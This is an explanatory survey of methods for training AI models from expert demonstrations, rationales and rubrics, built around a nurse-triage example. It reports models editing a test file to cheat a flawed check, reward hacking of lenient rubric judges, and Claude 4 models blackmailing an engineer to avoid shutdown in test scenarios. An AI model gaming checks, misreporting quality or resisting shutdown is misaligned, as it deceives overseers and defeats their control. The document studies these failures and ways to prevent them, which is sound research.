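The pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a teacher, so a teacher does at least as well with it as with the literal robot. A teacher adapts to the literal robot, and so does at least as well with it as someone who is just doing the task. The literal robot is the best partner for someone just doing the task, so that person does at least as well with it as with the pedagogic robot. Mistaking someone just doing the task for a teacher is therefore at least as bad as the opposite mistake.

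On Ho and colleagues' data, the literal robot did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that the teaching model was the better description of only 70% of the participants asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mix of participants, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The mix explains only part of the result, so people must also depart from the model in other ways.

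Making the model of the teacher more realistic did not help. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can predict people's actions more accurately but be worse for inferring their goals. For example, an error in the model of behaviour may cancel out an error in the learner's initial beliefs.

AI developers collect both kinds of demonstration. Hospital records show nurses doing their jobs, and nurses paid to write model answers know they are teaching. A nurse may ask about breathlessness in every model answer, but on the ward she skips the question when she can see that the patient is breathing easily. Developers should record which kind each demonstration is, and interpret it literally when in doubt. However, these experiments used simple grids, and professionals may teach more consistently.

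### Turning "an expert wrote this" into a reward

For written work, a developer can avoid modelling the expert's choices by training a second model, called a discriminator, to distinguish the expert's work from the learner's. The learner's reward is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an expert produced the learner's answer. Both models keep training, so the discriminator learns to detect new differences as the learner removes old ones. In 2016, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced this approach, called adversarial imitation, for sequences of actions.

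If experts produce an answer of type $z$ with probability $\rho(z)$ and the learner with probability $\pi(z)$, the best possible discriminator gives it the score

$$D(z) = \frac{\rho(z)}{\rho(z) + \pi(z)}$$

Suppose nurses call for an ECG in 80% of cases like the man with the aching jaw, and the triage model does so in 20%. An answer with an ECG then scores 0.8 and one without scores 0.2, so training makes ECGs more common. When the model also reaches 80%, both answers score 0.5 and training no longer favours ECGs. The reward changes throughout training and need not describe what the nurses value, so it matters less here that many rewards fit the same behaviour.

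### RARO: learning to reason without a checker

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, used this idea to teach language models to reason from expert answers alone. In their method, RARO, the same language model acts as both policy and critic. The policy writes a reasoning trace and an answer. The critic is given that answer and the expert's, without labels, and reasons about which is the expert's, with the option of declaring a tie.

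On the mathematical tasks, the critic received 1 point for identifying the expert's answer and 0.55 for declaring a tie, so choosing an answer had the higher expected reward only when its chance of being right was above 55%. The policy received 1 point when the critic mistook its answer for the expert's, and 0.6 when the critic declared a tie. Without ties, a critic comparing two equally good answers would have to guess, and the policy's reward would be mostly noise.

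The table gives accuracy on Countdown, where the model must make 24 from four given numbers, and on DeepMath, a broad set of mathematics problems. The last column shows how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to a published one on the same theme.

| Training | Countdown (1.5 billion parameters) | DeepMath (7 billion) | Poetry (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT on expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
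| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| RL with an automatic check | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

The models trained with RARO learned to search. On one Countdown puzzle, the model tried 20 combinations before it found one that worked, although the expert answers contained no such search. Doubling the token budget raised the RARO model's score to 61.3%, while the SFT model stayed at 40.7%.

The mathematical results may overstate how well RARO would work without a checker. When the expert's answer is a short final result, a critic can call a tie whenever the two answers match, which is close to checking against an answer key. Poetry is the better test of the intended use, but the poetry results depend on another model's judgments. On Countdown, the expert demonstrations came from GPT-5 rather than a person.

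Cai and colleagues found that the policy could also fool the critic by cycling through a set of tricks, returning to an old one after the critic had stopped detecting it. They countered this by taking half of the critic's examples from a store of all the policy's past answers. Without that store, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%. Even with it, rewards on the poetry task swung up and down during training.

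### VARL: correct, and done the way an expert would do it

Many tasks have an automatic check that covers only part of what matters. A program can test whether a bug fix works, but a programmer also wants a small change that is easy to review. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine the two signals in a method called VARL:

$$R(x,y) = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ passes the check}] \times D(\phi(y), x)$$

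where $\phi$ selects the part of the answer that the discriminator sees. An answer that fails the check earns nothing, however expert it looks.

In bug fixing, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept changes about as small as those of human programmers. RL with the unit tests alone reached similar accuracy, but it tended to rewrite the whole program, despite instructions not to in the prompt. SFT on the human fixes led to small changes that often didn't work.

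For stories, the check was whether another language model judged the story better than a human author's. VARL raised the win rate against human authors from 2% to 22%, according to a stronger judge than the one used in training. Stories from RL with the training judge alone won slightly more often, but more than half of them had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones.

The third task had a deliberately flawed check. The model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle in one file and return a second file, containing the test, unchanged. It could cheat by editing the test. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, and the model cheated in about 1% of answers. A model trained using RL with the flawed check learned to cheat almost every time, and a penalty for drifting from the SFT model did not prevent this.

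The formula for $D$ helps explain the difference. About 10% of the demonstrations, which came from OpenAI's o4-mini, also cheated. If the learner cheats 90% of the time, a cheating answer scores 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1 and an honest one 0.9. Cheating always passes the check, so its reward is 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. A learner that solves 20% of puzzles honestly gets a higher average reward, 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the developer added the two signals instead of multiplying them, both strategies would average 1.1. In the experiment, adding them led to much worse results on this task but made little difference in bug fixing. The protection depends on the demonstrations being mostly honest, since a discriminator would not learn to penalise a trick that the experts use as often as the learner.

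### What a discriminator can mistake for quality

A discriminator learns whatever distinguishes the expert's work from the learner's, and quality may be the hardest difference to detect. When Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the learner's stories swung between long and short. Training became steadier when the discriminator saw only summaries of plot, style and tone. In bug fixing, training on the discriminator's score alone produced small changes but no gain in accuracy, so the discriminator had evidently learned what a human fix looks like but not how to tell whether a fix works. RARO's critic reasons before it decides, which seems to help, since it called everything a tie without that step.

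The clinicians in WHBench wrote much shorter answers to medical questions than models usually do. A discriminator could therefore separate most of their answers from a model's by counting words, and the model would first learn to write less. The discriminator could use formatting and spelling mistakes in the same way. If some of the experts had secretly used a chatbot, the discriminator would also treat the chatbot's habits as signs of expertise.

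A discriminator can also penalise an answer for being better than the expert's. If the triage model asks about diabetes and the nurses never do, the discriminator can tell from that question that the answer is the model's. VARL's check doesn't solve this, because it gives no extra credit to a correct answer that goes beyond what experts usually do.

Before training, a developer can test for the simplest shortcuts by fitting a classifier that uses only length and formatting. If it can distinguish the nurses' advice from the model's, the discriminator probably will too, and the developer should remove those differences from the discriminator's inputs. During training, nurses can compare the model's earlier and later answers without knowing which is which. If the discriminator's scores keep rising while the nurses have no preference, the model is probably learning to sound like a nurse without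 giving better advice.

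## Training on experts' reasons

The score "urgency 2" doesn't show which detail made the man with the aching jaw urgent. The nurse based it on his sweating, but a model trained on her score could just as easily link the score to his age. With enough cases, the model would learn that many men of 58 with an aching jaw just have toothache. If the nurse also gives her reason, the model might learn the same thing from far fewer cases. Researchers have tried to use experts' reasons in this way for about twenty years, with mixed results.

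### Marking the evidence

An expert can give a reason without writing anything, by highlighting part of the input. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had annotators highlight the evidence for each label, in the hope of training a classifier on fewer examples. The classifier then had to be more confident about the full text than about a copy without the highlighted words:

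$$f(x) - f(x_{-h}) \ge \mu$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's score for the expert's label, $x_{-h}$ is the text without the highlighted words, and $\mu$ is a margin. If the nurse highlights "sweating", a model that relies on the man's age breaks this condition, because deleting "sweating" leaves its score unchanged.

In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) also modelled how a particular annotator chooses what to highlight. They assumed that the annotator knows the right settings for the classifier and picks passages partly at random, so the highlights are evidence about those settings. Inverse RL similarly uses a driver's actions as evidence about the driver's goals.

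A highlight shows where the evidence is but not why it matters. The nurse can't use one to explain that normal blood pressure doesn't rule out a heart attack, and she can't highlight the patient's grey face, because the description doesn't mention it.

### Explanations as extra text

Language models can learn from reasons in ordinary sentences. An early and very large collection is e-SNLI, from 2018, in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It has about 549,000 training examples, each with a short explanation by a person. A model can learn to write the explanation along with the label, by lowering the sum of two losses:

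$$L = L_{\text{label}} + L_{\text{explanation}}$$

Researchers hoped that learning to explain the labels would also make the model better at choosing them. Yao, Sen and colleagues (*Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, 2023) tested this on two sets of common-sense questions with human explanations. They trained a small language model, T5, in three ways on each set.

| Training | Accuracy on CoS-E | Accuracy on ECQA |
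|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 69.5% | 57.2% |
| The model writes an explanation as well as the answer | 64.6% | 51.3% |
| The model reads the human explanation with the question | 87.8% | 98.9% |

Having to write explanations made the model less accurate. Yao and colleagues suggest that writing them made the task harder, while the model did not explicitly use its explanation when it chose the answer.

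The model's large gains from reading explanations are less useful than they look. The people who wrote the explanations already knew the right answers, and an explanation often reveals the answer. More training data hardly improved accuracy in this setting, so Yao and colleagues conclude that the model was not learning anything new from the explanations. It had learned to rely on them, and without them it did worse than a model that had never seen any. A triage model trained this way would need a nurse to explain each case before it could score the patient.

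Hase and Bansal also argued in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2021) that explanations work best as input. They defined an explanation as the kind of answer a person might give to "Why does data point x have label y?" This helps explain the difficulty, because the question starts from the label and so the expert justifies an answer instead of showing how to reach it.

### Reasons before the answer

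If the model writes its reasons first, the answer can depend on them. The probability of answer $y$ to question $x$ then adds up over all the rationales $z$ that the model might write:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

A reasoning trace works in the same way. In *MUSE*, Cohen and Hope (2026) tested whether rationales help when a model writes them between the problem and the solution. They collected 32,557 technical problems from scientific papers, each with a solution and the authors' reason for choosing it. For each of two models, one copy learned to go straight from the problem to the solution, and another learned to write the rationale first. Both copies had SFT and then RL on the same examples, so only the rationale differed. GPT-5 scored their solutions to 156 new problems from 1 to 10.

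| Model and criterion | Solution only | Rationale, then solution | Before this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, novelty | 3.09 | 3.80 | 4.21 |
| Qwen3-32B, technical detail | 3.22 | 4.05 | 4.53 |
| Qwen3-32B, feasibility | 6.89 | 7.18 | 7.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, novelty | 2.65 | 2.73 | 2.65 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, technical detail | 2.98 | 2.96 | 3.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, feasibility | 6.34 | 6.32 | 6.34 |

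Qwen clearly did better when trained with rationales than without them. GPT-5 rated the solution from the copy trained with rationales as better on 63% of problems, and the solution from the copy trained without them as better on 21%. But Qwen scored highest before any of this training, so the rationales may mainly have limited the damage from training on short finished solutions. The rationales made no significant difference to the DeepSeek model.

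The test also can't separate the effect of the rationales' content from the effect of writing anything before the solution. A third copy trained on rationales from the wrong problems would have helped to distinguish the two. The rationales were also imperfect, because Cohen and Hope used language models to extract and rewrite them. In an audit by another model, only about 74% were the authors' own justification. Scientists often leave their reasons implicit, so there may have been nothing better to extract.

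### Approving each step

Experts can also judge a model's reasons instead of writing their own. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people read model-written solutions to mathematics problems and mark each step as right, wrong or neutral, up to the first mistake. A reward model learned to predict these marks. Its score for a solution is the probability that every step is right, calculated by multiplying the probabilities for each step. Three steps with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.30 give a score of 0.28, and the low probability for the third step shows where the solution probably went wrong.

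The project collected about 800,000 marks. When this reward model chose among many attempts at each problem, it picked a correct one for 78% of test problems, compared with 72% for a reward model that had learned only from final answers. The two models were trained on different data, but marking steps also gave better results in smaller experiments with matched data.

Having experts mark each step of a model's work catches bad reasoning behind a correct answer. It also suits experts who can recognise a mistake more easily than they can explain their own method. Because the model wrote the text being marked, an unfamiliar style isn't a problem.

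Scoring each step of a solution by hand requires someone to read the solution closely. Researchers later found a cheaper method, in which a model continues many times from a given step and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. This method works only when the right answer is known. DeepSeek tried step-level rewards while developing R1 and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts. It found general reasoning hard to divide into clear steps, and it warned that using a model to score steps leads to reward hacking.

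### Hints only after failure

A model that trains with hints from an expert's solution may come to depend on them. Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, try to prevent this as follows:

1. The model attempts each problem several times without help.
2. If every attempt fails, the model gets a hint on the next pass through the data, consisting of the opening of a reference solution. Each further failure makes the hint longer, and a success makes it shorter.
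3. The developer keeps an attempt made with a hint only if it scores higher than all the attempts made without one.
4. Training raises the probability of that attempt given the original problem, without the hint.

The last step matters most for avoiding dependence on the hint, because it teaches the model to produce the solution without one. With four unaided attempts per pass, the hint tends to shrink once the model solves the problem in more than about 16% of attempts.

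Phan and colleagues tested the method in a simulation where the reference solutions were partly wrong. Each hard problem required four difficult decisions, and the solutions gave bad advice on three of the eight types of decision. Ordinary RL solved none of the hard test problems. Training on the reference solutions as targets solved 12.8%, close to the $(5/8)^4$, or 15%, of problems that would avoid all the bad advice if the decisions were random. A model that was always shown the full solution in training solved 1%, no better than chance, because it had learned to read off the final answer. The new method solved 99.5%, although it kept an average of 7.4 attempts made with hints in each run.

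The gains were smaller on real problems. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 26.8% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 19.7% when trained with ordinary RL. The method also needs an automatic check, which protects the model from an expert's mistakes by discarding the wrong answers those mistakes lead to.

### Does it matter what the reasons are?

The quickest way to test a set of explanations is to put them in a prompt, without changing the model's parameters. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, gave four language models six solved examples in each prompt, with or without explanations. Human explanations made almost no difference to average accuracy, which was 77.3% with them and 79.1% without them on ECQA, and 72.6% with them and 72.4% without them on e-SNLI. Both differences are smaller than the variation between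 runs.

Explanations written by o3-mini, an OpenAI model, had much larger effects, raising accuracy at spotting sarcasm from 58.7% to 81.4% but lowering accuracy on e-SNLI from 72.4% to 60.8%. Much of the improvement on sarcasm may have come from getting the models to reason at all, since they scored 75.2% when the prompt contained no examples and only told them to think step by step.

Dhaini and colleagues also paired examples with human explanations written for other examples. This did not hurt performance on ECQA, so the models were apparently making little use of what the explanations contained. On e-SNLI, accuracy fell by 10.6 percentage points. The models did use the explanations there, but mismatched explanations lowered accuracy more than correct ones raised it.

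Avsian, Richardson and colleagues (2026) found a clearer benefit in *FLEx*, where people tested each explanation on the model while writing it. The researchers sorted a model's mistakes into groups and picked a typical one from each. A person then explained what had gone wrong and revised the explanation until the model got the question right after reading it. If several attempts failed, the person moved on to another mistake. GPT-4o mini condensed the 4 to 11 successful explanations into a short summary, which went into the prompt for every new question.

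Across 11 models and three benchmarks, summaries of tested explanations raised accuracy by an average of about 7.4 percentage points over ordinary step-by-step prompting. The gain ranged from 12 points on a test of following instructions to less than 2 on grade-school mathematics. Summaries based on correct solutions lowered accuracy by 0.67 points, and summaries of untested explanations lowered it by 3.77. But people wrote the tested explanations and GPT-4o mini wrote the untested ones, so the difference between those two may be due to who wrote them as well as to the testing.

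An explanation that just gave the answer would pass this test too. Condensing the explanations into general advice probably removed most of these answers. It was also essential, because using the full explanations lowered accuracy by 2.04 points. The advice was partly specific to each model. On one benchmark, advice based on its own mistakes raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score by 8.1 points, while advice based on other models' mistakes changed it by between −0.1 and +6.7 points.

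Experts who write rationales for training data rarely see how their rationales affect the model. A hospital could easily show a nurse who writes a rationale whether the model scores the case correctly after reading it, and let her revise it if the model doesn't.

### Plausible reasons that did not produce the answer

Rationalisation means giving a plausible reason that played no part in reaching the answer. People often do this without realising it, and a language model can do it whenever someone gives it an answer and asks for a justification. If a model has to justify "urgency 2" for the man with the aching jaw, it might cite his age, which is 58. A model trained on many such reasons could start sending every 58-year-old with toothache for an ECG.

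Invented reasons can still be useful training material. In *Weasel*, a web agent completed 16.4% of test tasks before training, only 17.0% after training on expert actions with the dataset's original reasons, and 21.2% after training on the same actions with reasons the model had made up itself. The larger improvement probably came from the reasons being in a style familiar to the model. The method doesn't check whether a reason is relevant to the action.

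It is difficult to check whether an explanation reflects how a model reaches its answers, because there is no agreed way to measure this. Dhaini and colleagues applied two published measures to models' explanations of their own answers, and the measures disagreed about half the time. Using the highest-scoring explanations raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point compared with random ones, and using the lowest-scoring ones reduced it by about 4.

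### Keeping only the reasons that help

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LeAct*, avoid the question of which reason is the true one and test whether a reason helps the model predict the expert's action. For situation $x$, expert action $y$ and candidate reason $z$, they calculate

$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid x, z) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

and keep the reason only if $\Delta$ is positive. The second term is the model's usual probability of the action, averaged over several reasoning traces that it writes without knowing what the expert did.

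Suppose the triage model usually gives "urgency 2" a probability of 0.2. After the reason "Jaw pain with sweating can mean a heart attack", the probability rises to 0.5, so $\Delta = \ln 0.5 - \ln 0.2 \approx 0.92$. The reason "This patient should not have to wait too long" also fits urgency 2, but if the probability stays at 0.2, $\Delta$ is zero and the developer discards the reason.

In LeAct, the model receives the situation and a rough description of the expert's choice, such as "mostly fold with occasional calls", and writes eight explanations. Training uses up to two explanations with the highest positive $\Delta$, each followed by the expert's actual choice. This process runs three times.

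Most of the experts were programs that calculate nearly perfect play in poker-like games but don't produce reasons for it. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with LeAct and compared the results with training on the actions alone and with expert iteration, in which the model reasons without seeing the expert's choice and then trains on the attempts that came closest to it. They measured exploitability, which is how much a perfect opponent could win from the model. In a test with card ranks that were missing from the training data, exploitability was 0.72 for LeAct, 2.07 for expert iteration and 2.11 for actions alone. In a larger game, Flop Hold'em, LeAct beat the model trained on actions alone by 0.060 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.013 (a big blind is a forced bet). In the smallest game, with 4,032 situations, reasons were unnecessary because the model could memorise what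 to do.

The model played worse when Yang and colleagues kept a random explanation for each situation instead of the one with the highest $\Delta$. They also tested a common shortcut, replacing the model's answer with the expert's but keeping the model's reasoning. Doing this with expert iteration raised exploitability from 0.44 to 1.03. The reasoning had led to the model's own answer, so it was a poor match for the expert's.

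The robotics experiment, which involved stacking cubes in a simulator, provides less evidence about $\Delta$. The expert actions came from successful attempts by stronger language models. These attempts gave a single action at each step instead of a set of probabilities, so the researchers replaced $\Delta$ with a score for matching that action. On 20 tasks that the stronger models had not fully solved, LeAct scored 0.58 for placing cubes correctly, compared with 0.48 for its starting model and 0.40 for training on actions alone. On familiar tasks, its best attempts were better than those of the other models, but its typical attempt was the worst. In all these experiments, LeAct and expert iteration also started from reasoning written by a stronger language model, so the method has not yet been shown to work from actions alone.

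A high $\Delta$ shows that a reason is useful to the model, not that it is true. The statement "His face is grey" would make "urgency 2" more likely even if the model had invented it. A reason that just named the expert's action would also score very well. Yang and colleagues used the rough descriptions to guard against this, and found that explanations quoting the expert's exact probabilities scored lower on average than the others. A poker model can see everything the solver uses, but a triage model can't see the patient, so a hospital using this test would also need to check that each reason mentions only facts in the description.

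The hospital could also calculate $\Delta$ for the nurses' own rationales. It could then easily pick out the cases where $\Delta$ is near zero and discuss them with the nurse who wrote the rationale. A value near zero would not prove her wrong, since the model may know too little medicine to use what she wrote.

### Reasons for rules of conduct

AI companies also have to decide whether to teach a model why it should follow their rules of conduct. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new "constitution" for its Claude models. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the document is meant to teach the chatbot how to think as well as what to do.

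*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic on this idea. In earlier tests, Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional scenarios, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios, had Claude respond to them, and kept only the responses in which it did not misbehave. For some sets, they added an instruction, such as to consider the ethics carefully and be open with people, which led Claude to also discuss its values. They removed the instruction before training. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three test scenarios after training on each set.

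| Training data | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None of these examples | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar scenarios | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice, before Claude revised it to fit the constitution | 19% |

The advice in the last two rows used about a tenth as much text as the first sets of scenarios. It was also very different from the test, since a user had the dilemma and Claude only had to give a thoughtful answer. The model trained on it also did best on a broader automated assessment. Training on scenarios close to the test can hide a problem without solving it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude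 Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI characters, with narration that explains the characters' reasons. A large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers are unsure what makes the stories work, and they don't expect any of these methods to prevent reward hacking when the training tasks encourage it.

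Claude wrote all of these reasons, guided by a constitution, so the results don't show that reasons written by human experts would work as well. They also don't show that the reasons alone made the difference. The researchers got similar results when every set had 8,000 examples, so quantity doesn't explain the difference. But some of the added instructions told Claude to be open and to leave important decisions to people, so its conduct may have improved along with its reasoning. A cleaner test would be to take the responses that led to 3% misconduct, delete only the sentences about ethics, and train another copy of the model on the rest. If misconduct then rose back towards 15%, that would show the reasons were responsible.

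## Turning expert standards into rubrics for reward

One pass of reinforcement learning (RL) over 20,000 triage cases, with 16 attempts at each, produces 320,000 answers, far more than a senior nurse could grade. A judge model can score them all if it has a rubric for each case.

### From criteria to a reward

The simplest rubric reward adds up the weights of the criteria that the judge marks as met. Developers often divide this sum by the points available, so that the reward is a weighted share:

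$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

As before, $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Full marks are now always 1, however long the rubric is.

For the man with the aching jaw, suppose the nurse gives 5 points for naming a heart attack as the likely condition, 3 for saying that it is urgent and 2 for mentioning follow-up. A short, accurate answer that omits follow-up scores 8/10, or 0.8. A second answer covers all three points in six padded paragraphs but falsely claims that his normal blood pressure means his heart is not in danger. It scores 1.0, so RL would favour it, even though the false claim could lead a nurse to let him wait.

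The nurse can fix this by adding a negative criterion that subtracts 4 points if the answer makes that claim about blood pressure. The padded answer then scores (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6, and the accurate one still scores 0.8. Any penalty above 2 points would rank the accurate answer higher, because it lost only the 2 points for follow-up.

Some developers instead award points for avoiding the fault and add them to the maximum. The accurate answer then scores 12/14, or 0.86, and the padded one 10/14, or 0.71. Both versions have the same effect in group relative policy optimisation, because it standardises the scores within each group, but scores from one version can't be compared with scores from the other.

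The nurse's new criterion catches only one false claim. A penalty for any false medical claim would cover many more, but the judge would need to know enough medicine to apply it.

### HealthBench as a source of rubrics

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is the best-known collection of expert rubrics. According to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), it contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians. The criteria have weights from −10 to +10. Most apply to a single conversation, but 34 are shared by many conversations.

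GPT-4.1 usually acts as the judge. Its verdicts match those of physicians with a macro-F1 of 0.709, close to how well physicians match each other. Scores still depend on which judge is used. When *MeditronFO* (2026) used a different judge to score one of OpenAI's models, the model scored 6.4 points lower than OpenAI had reported on the shared criteria but higher on the full benchmark, so no single correction could make the two judges' scores comparable.

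Writing separate criteria for every conversation took hundreds of physicians. RubricsTree, a system from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google Research, reduces this work by reusing criteria. A physician-led panel reviewed 4,000 real health queries and wrote just over 100 yes-or-no criteria. A model then picks the relevant ones for each new query. The resulting verdicts agreed more closely with those of six other experts than did verdicts from an earlier method based on general principles (a kappa of 0.787 compared with 0.431).

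### Training with rubrics as the reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether rubrics work as a training signal. It used about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

The researchers combined the criteria in two ways. In the explicit version, the judge marked each criterion separately and a program calculated the weighted share of criteria met. In the implicit version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer one score from 1 to 10. The implicit version did better overall, perhaps because the judge could account for things that fixed weights leave out. But it is harder to audit, because a single score doesn't show which criteria the answer failed.

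Compared with a judge that gave scores from 1 to 10 without a rubric, the best version improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. These are relative gains, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 20% to about 26%. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "contains correct information", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

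GPT-4o and o3-mini, not experts, generated the rubrics in these main experiments. They used reference answers from existing datasets, and stronger language models may have written some of those answers. Gunjal and colleagues tested expert-written rubrics in a smaller experiment, with 3,500 HealthBench questions for training and 1,000 for testing.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
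| RL, judge has no rubric | 23.9% |
| RL, judge compares with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| RL, model-written rubric without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| RL, physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| RL, model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The reference answers helped much more as a source of criteria than the expert answers did as text to copy. The physicians' rubrics were not clearly better than rubrics that a model derived from a reference answer, even though physicians had also written the test criteria. A model may therefore be able to write most of a rubric if an expert has already supplied the content.

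In another experiment, leaving out the negative criteria made no difference to the score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that it is hard for a model to predict which mistakes will matter. Confusion over whether the weights should be positive or negative may also have contributed. Their method gave these criteria positive weights, on the assumption that each described avoiding a fault. But one of their published medical examples reads "Does not mention the risks" of correcting a patient's blood acidity too fast. A judge that took this literally would reward an answer for leaving out the warning.

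### When the judge gives credit too easily

Training on a rubric can go wrong if the judge credits an answer for criteria it doesn't meet. It can also go wrong if the rubric omits something important, even when the judge applies every criterion correctly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with model-written rubrics. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models checked the results but had no influence on training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit and calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

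| Training judge | Wrong share of new credit, medicine | Wrong share of new credit, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's scores stopped improving. The medical model's HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 and then fell to 0.277. With the strong judge, the score finished at 0.316.

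On ordinary answers, the weak judge had a macro-F1 of 0.763 against medical experts' verdicts, and the strong one 0.802. But during training, the weak judge gave about seven times as much wrong credit, a much larger difference than those scores would have predicted. RL reinforces any answer that earns points, even undeserved ones, so grading mistakes that are rare at first can become common.

The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The examples here are invented.

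| Judge's mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gives full credit when only part of a criterion is met | 36.0% | The criterion requires an ECG and a place where staff can see him; the answer mentions only the ECG |
| Treats something implied as if it were stated | 34.6% | The criterion requires the answer to say the case is urgent; the answer says "A doctor may want heart tests" |
| Accepts something related but different | 29.4% | The criterion requires "heart attack"; the answer says "a heart condition" |

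The strong judge made fewer mistakes of every kind, but in almost the same proportions, so the model being trained could still exploit those that remained. Rewriting the criteria can help where a better judge doesn't. For example, if the ECG and the place to wait are separate criteria, the judge can't give full credit to a response that includes only one of them.

Developers can look for this problem by having a second, stronger judge score a sample of answers during training. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no second judge. The model writes answers with access to the rubric, and the developer measures the probability that the same model assigns to those answers without it. If training is working, that probability rises. With the weak judge, it stopped rising at about the time the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward was still increasing.

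Other researchers have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the rubric keeps changing. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately give a judge known biases to study when a model starts to exploit each one. Expert demonstrations can also help, as they did in VARL's arithmetic test.

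### When the rubric leaves out what matters

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the answers of the medical model trained with the strong judge to those of the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without using the rubric.

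| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% concerned errors or things to avoid. During training, answers went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind of criterion to 42.5%, but met a slightly smaller share of the second kind. They also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and made more false claims.

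A model would learn to write more if extra sentences raised its average score. Suppose an extra sentence has a 20% chance of meeting a criterion worth 3 points and a 20% chance of containing a false claim. Without penalties, the sentence adds 0.6 points on average. A 4-point penalty for any false claim would subtract 0.8 points on average, so adding the sentence would lower the expected score. But if the penalty covers only one in ten of the false claims the model might make, it subtracts only 0.08 points on average, and the sentence still raises the expected score. Even a penalty for any false claim doesn't discourage more of them after the first, because an answer can lose those 4 points only once.

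The judges may have preferred the original model partly because, when they had no rubric, they were instructed to count false claims and mark down padding, which the rubrics mostly left out. The researchers also didn't test whether adding penalties would have prevented the decline. Still, the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench, which put 22.5% of their weight on errors and things to avoid, produced a milder version of the same conflict. On questions where both kinds of judging had a clear winner, the panel preferred the trained model 68% of the time with these rubrics but the original model 57% of the time without them.

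Rubrics can also miss a single dangerous error in an otherwise good answer. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took model-written answers to questions from HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks and inserted one error into each. They scored both versions with the same rubric and judge. The scores often stayed the same, including in one case where the error multiplied a dose by a hundred. Doctors and other clinical reviewers checked a sample of the errors, and in 80.3% of their reviews they said the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

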